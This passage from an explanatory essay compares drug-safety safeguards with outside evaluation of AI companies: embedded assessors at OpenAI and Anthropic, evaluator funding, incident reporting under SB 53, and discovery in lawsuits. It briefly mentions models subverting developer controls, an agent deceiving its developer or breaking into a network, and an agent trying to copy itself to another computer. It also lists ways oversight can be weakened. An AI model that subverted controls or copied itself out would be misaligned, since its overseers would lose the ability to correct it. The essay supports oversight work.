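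Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government and can get a bank to change its behaviour, while METR can only publish. An AI company could also end the arrangement.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the company's programme, which began in November under agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developer's controls. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will examine the models' inner workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat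 Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, a power that drug sponsors don't have over FDA inspectors. OpenAI may also ask for redactions. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can't publish those results, but the unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know where the gaps are.

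Conversations with staff are the most contested part. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

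In September, OpenAI also published four areas it would like safety assessors to study, along with seven principles, one of which is that the company should have time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a safety test was badly designed.

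### The dismissals at OpenAI

Six weeks before OpenAI announced its assessors, news broke that it had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, over contacts with an outside safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the safety researchers it fired had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. It called this a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. In an open letter dated 8 October, the researchers denied mishandling information and warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak (Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026)). Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he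 communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

Outsiders cannot judge who is right without seeing the messages and the rules. OpenAI has an interest in controlling its secrets, and a company that could not trust its staff to keep them would give outside assessors less access. But even a justified dismissal can make employees more careful about what they tell an assessor. California's SB 53 protects AI company staff who report a catastrophic danger to public officials or to responsible people inside the company. The law does not mention private evaluators, so an employee who reports to one may have less protection.

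### Who pays the evaluators

Drug companies pay their FDA fees into a common pool, and none of them can choose a more lenient regulator. AI developers choose their evaluators, so those evaluators are more like the contract research organisations that drug companies hire.

In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic also says that the money should come from a shared pool or from governments, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so it depends on Anthropic both as a paid evaluator and as a customer. A drug reviewer with similar ties to a sponsor would have to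 step aside, though these ties do not show that Accenture's evaluations will be lenient.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It relies on donations. METR (2025) estimated that it could use about $5 million for each main line of work in 2026. Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture averages $200 million a year, 40 times that estimate. Transluce is also working at OpenAI without pay, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

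Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator, because a developer it offends may deny it further access. Job moves and acquisitions can also tie evaluators to developers. Mowshowitz relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If developers paid compulsory fees into a pool and a public body assigned the evaluators, developers could not shop for a lenient one. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on government support for evaluators, including their funding, by 15 December.

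### Reporting incidents

AI law has copied incident reporting more directly than any other drug safeguard. SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to tell California about a critical safety incident, the same period a drug sponsor usually has to report a serious, unexpected reaction. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an authority that can act. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

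AI developers could in principle learn more from an incident than drug companies can. Merck could not look up everyone who had taken Vioxx and count their heart attacks, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers may have records of every conversation. When someone reports a harmful answer, the developer can search for similar ones and calculate how often they occur. It cannot do this for open models running on other people's computers, or for business customers whose contracts forbid it from keeping their data.

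The weak point is SB 53's definitions, since most of its categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. An AI agent that broke into another company's network without hurting anyone might not count, unless it had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The FDA's reporting rules also cover suspected reactions. A similar rule for AI would cover near misses during testing and internal use, such as an agent that tried to copy itself to another computer and failed. Companies would object to the paperwork, and a regulator would need enough staff to read the reports. Even complete reporting would miss harms that nobody connects with AI.

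### What lawsuits have revealed

Legal discovery has also exposed unpublished research at technology companies. School districts and others have sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap over harm to young users, and a filing in that litigation revealed a study called Project Mercury, which Meta began in 2020. Reuters reported in November 2025 that people in the study who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the research and did not publish the result. One employee compared keeping quiet about it to tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes.

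Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of picking misleading quotations. The objection to the method may be sound, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so, as in an unblinded drug trial. But researchers usually respond to a flawed study by running a better one.

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta produced documents about the company's chatbots. Reuters reported in January 2026 that staff had warned the company's AI companions could have sexual conversations, and that Mark Zuckerberg had still approved letting minors use them. Meta called the state's account selective and said the documents showed Zuckerberg had wanted to keep explicit companions away from younger users.

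Courts can also compel a company to hand over transcripts. In November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to give the *New York Times* and other publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, for use in their copyright suit. Another judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers' lawyers and experts can study the sample, but the public can't.

Some of the most disturbing evidence in suits over suicides was available without discovery. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone before they sued OpenAI. Discovery could reveal what the company knew about such conversations and how it had tested the model, but early settlements can prevent that. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several families' suits over harm to teenagers.

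None of these cases has yet revealed much about tests for catastrophic abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A court can't act until an injured person or someone else with a legal claim sues, which would be too late for the worst dangers. Discovery may also discourage research, because a company can't be forced to hand over a study it never ran. Drug sponsors can't skip trials, because they need them to sell their drugs, but most AI developers in the United States still decide for themselves which dangers to test for.

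### The safeguards side by side

Access to transcripts looks like the easiest of these safeguards to extend, because the records exist and some evaluators already see them. A register of runs would take the most new work.

| Drug safeguard | AI equivalent | Position in December 2026 | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis fixed in advance | Tasks, grading rules and threshold fixed before the test | Developers publish thresholds, often loosely worded; no US duty to file a full plan | Trying the test before writing the plan; planning a weak test |
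| Trial registration | A register of every run that bears on a named danger | No regulator keeps one | Calling an unwelcome run informal, or the model a different version |
| Participant-level data | Transcripts and logs | A few evaluators see some under contract | Letting the developer choose the sample; reasoning that omits the real cause |
| Site inspections | Assessors working inside the company | Voluntary programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI | Company control over staff, access and redactions; employees afraid to talk |
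| Adverse event reports | Incident reports | California and the EU require them for serious cases | Narrow definitions; harms that nobody traces to a model |
| Pooled user fees | A common fund, with a public body assigning evaluators | Developers pay evaluators directly, or evaluators work unpaid | Shopping for a lenient evaluator; fear of losing access |
| Discovery | Discovery | Suits have exposed internal research and warnings at Meta | Settlement, secrecy orders, or no injured plaintiff |
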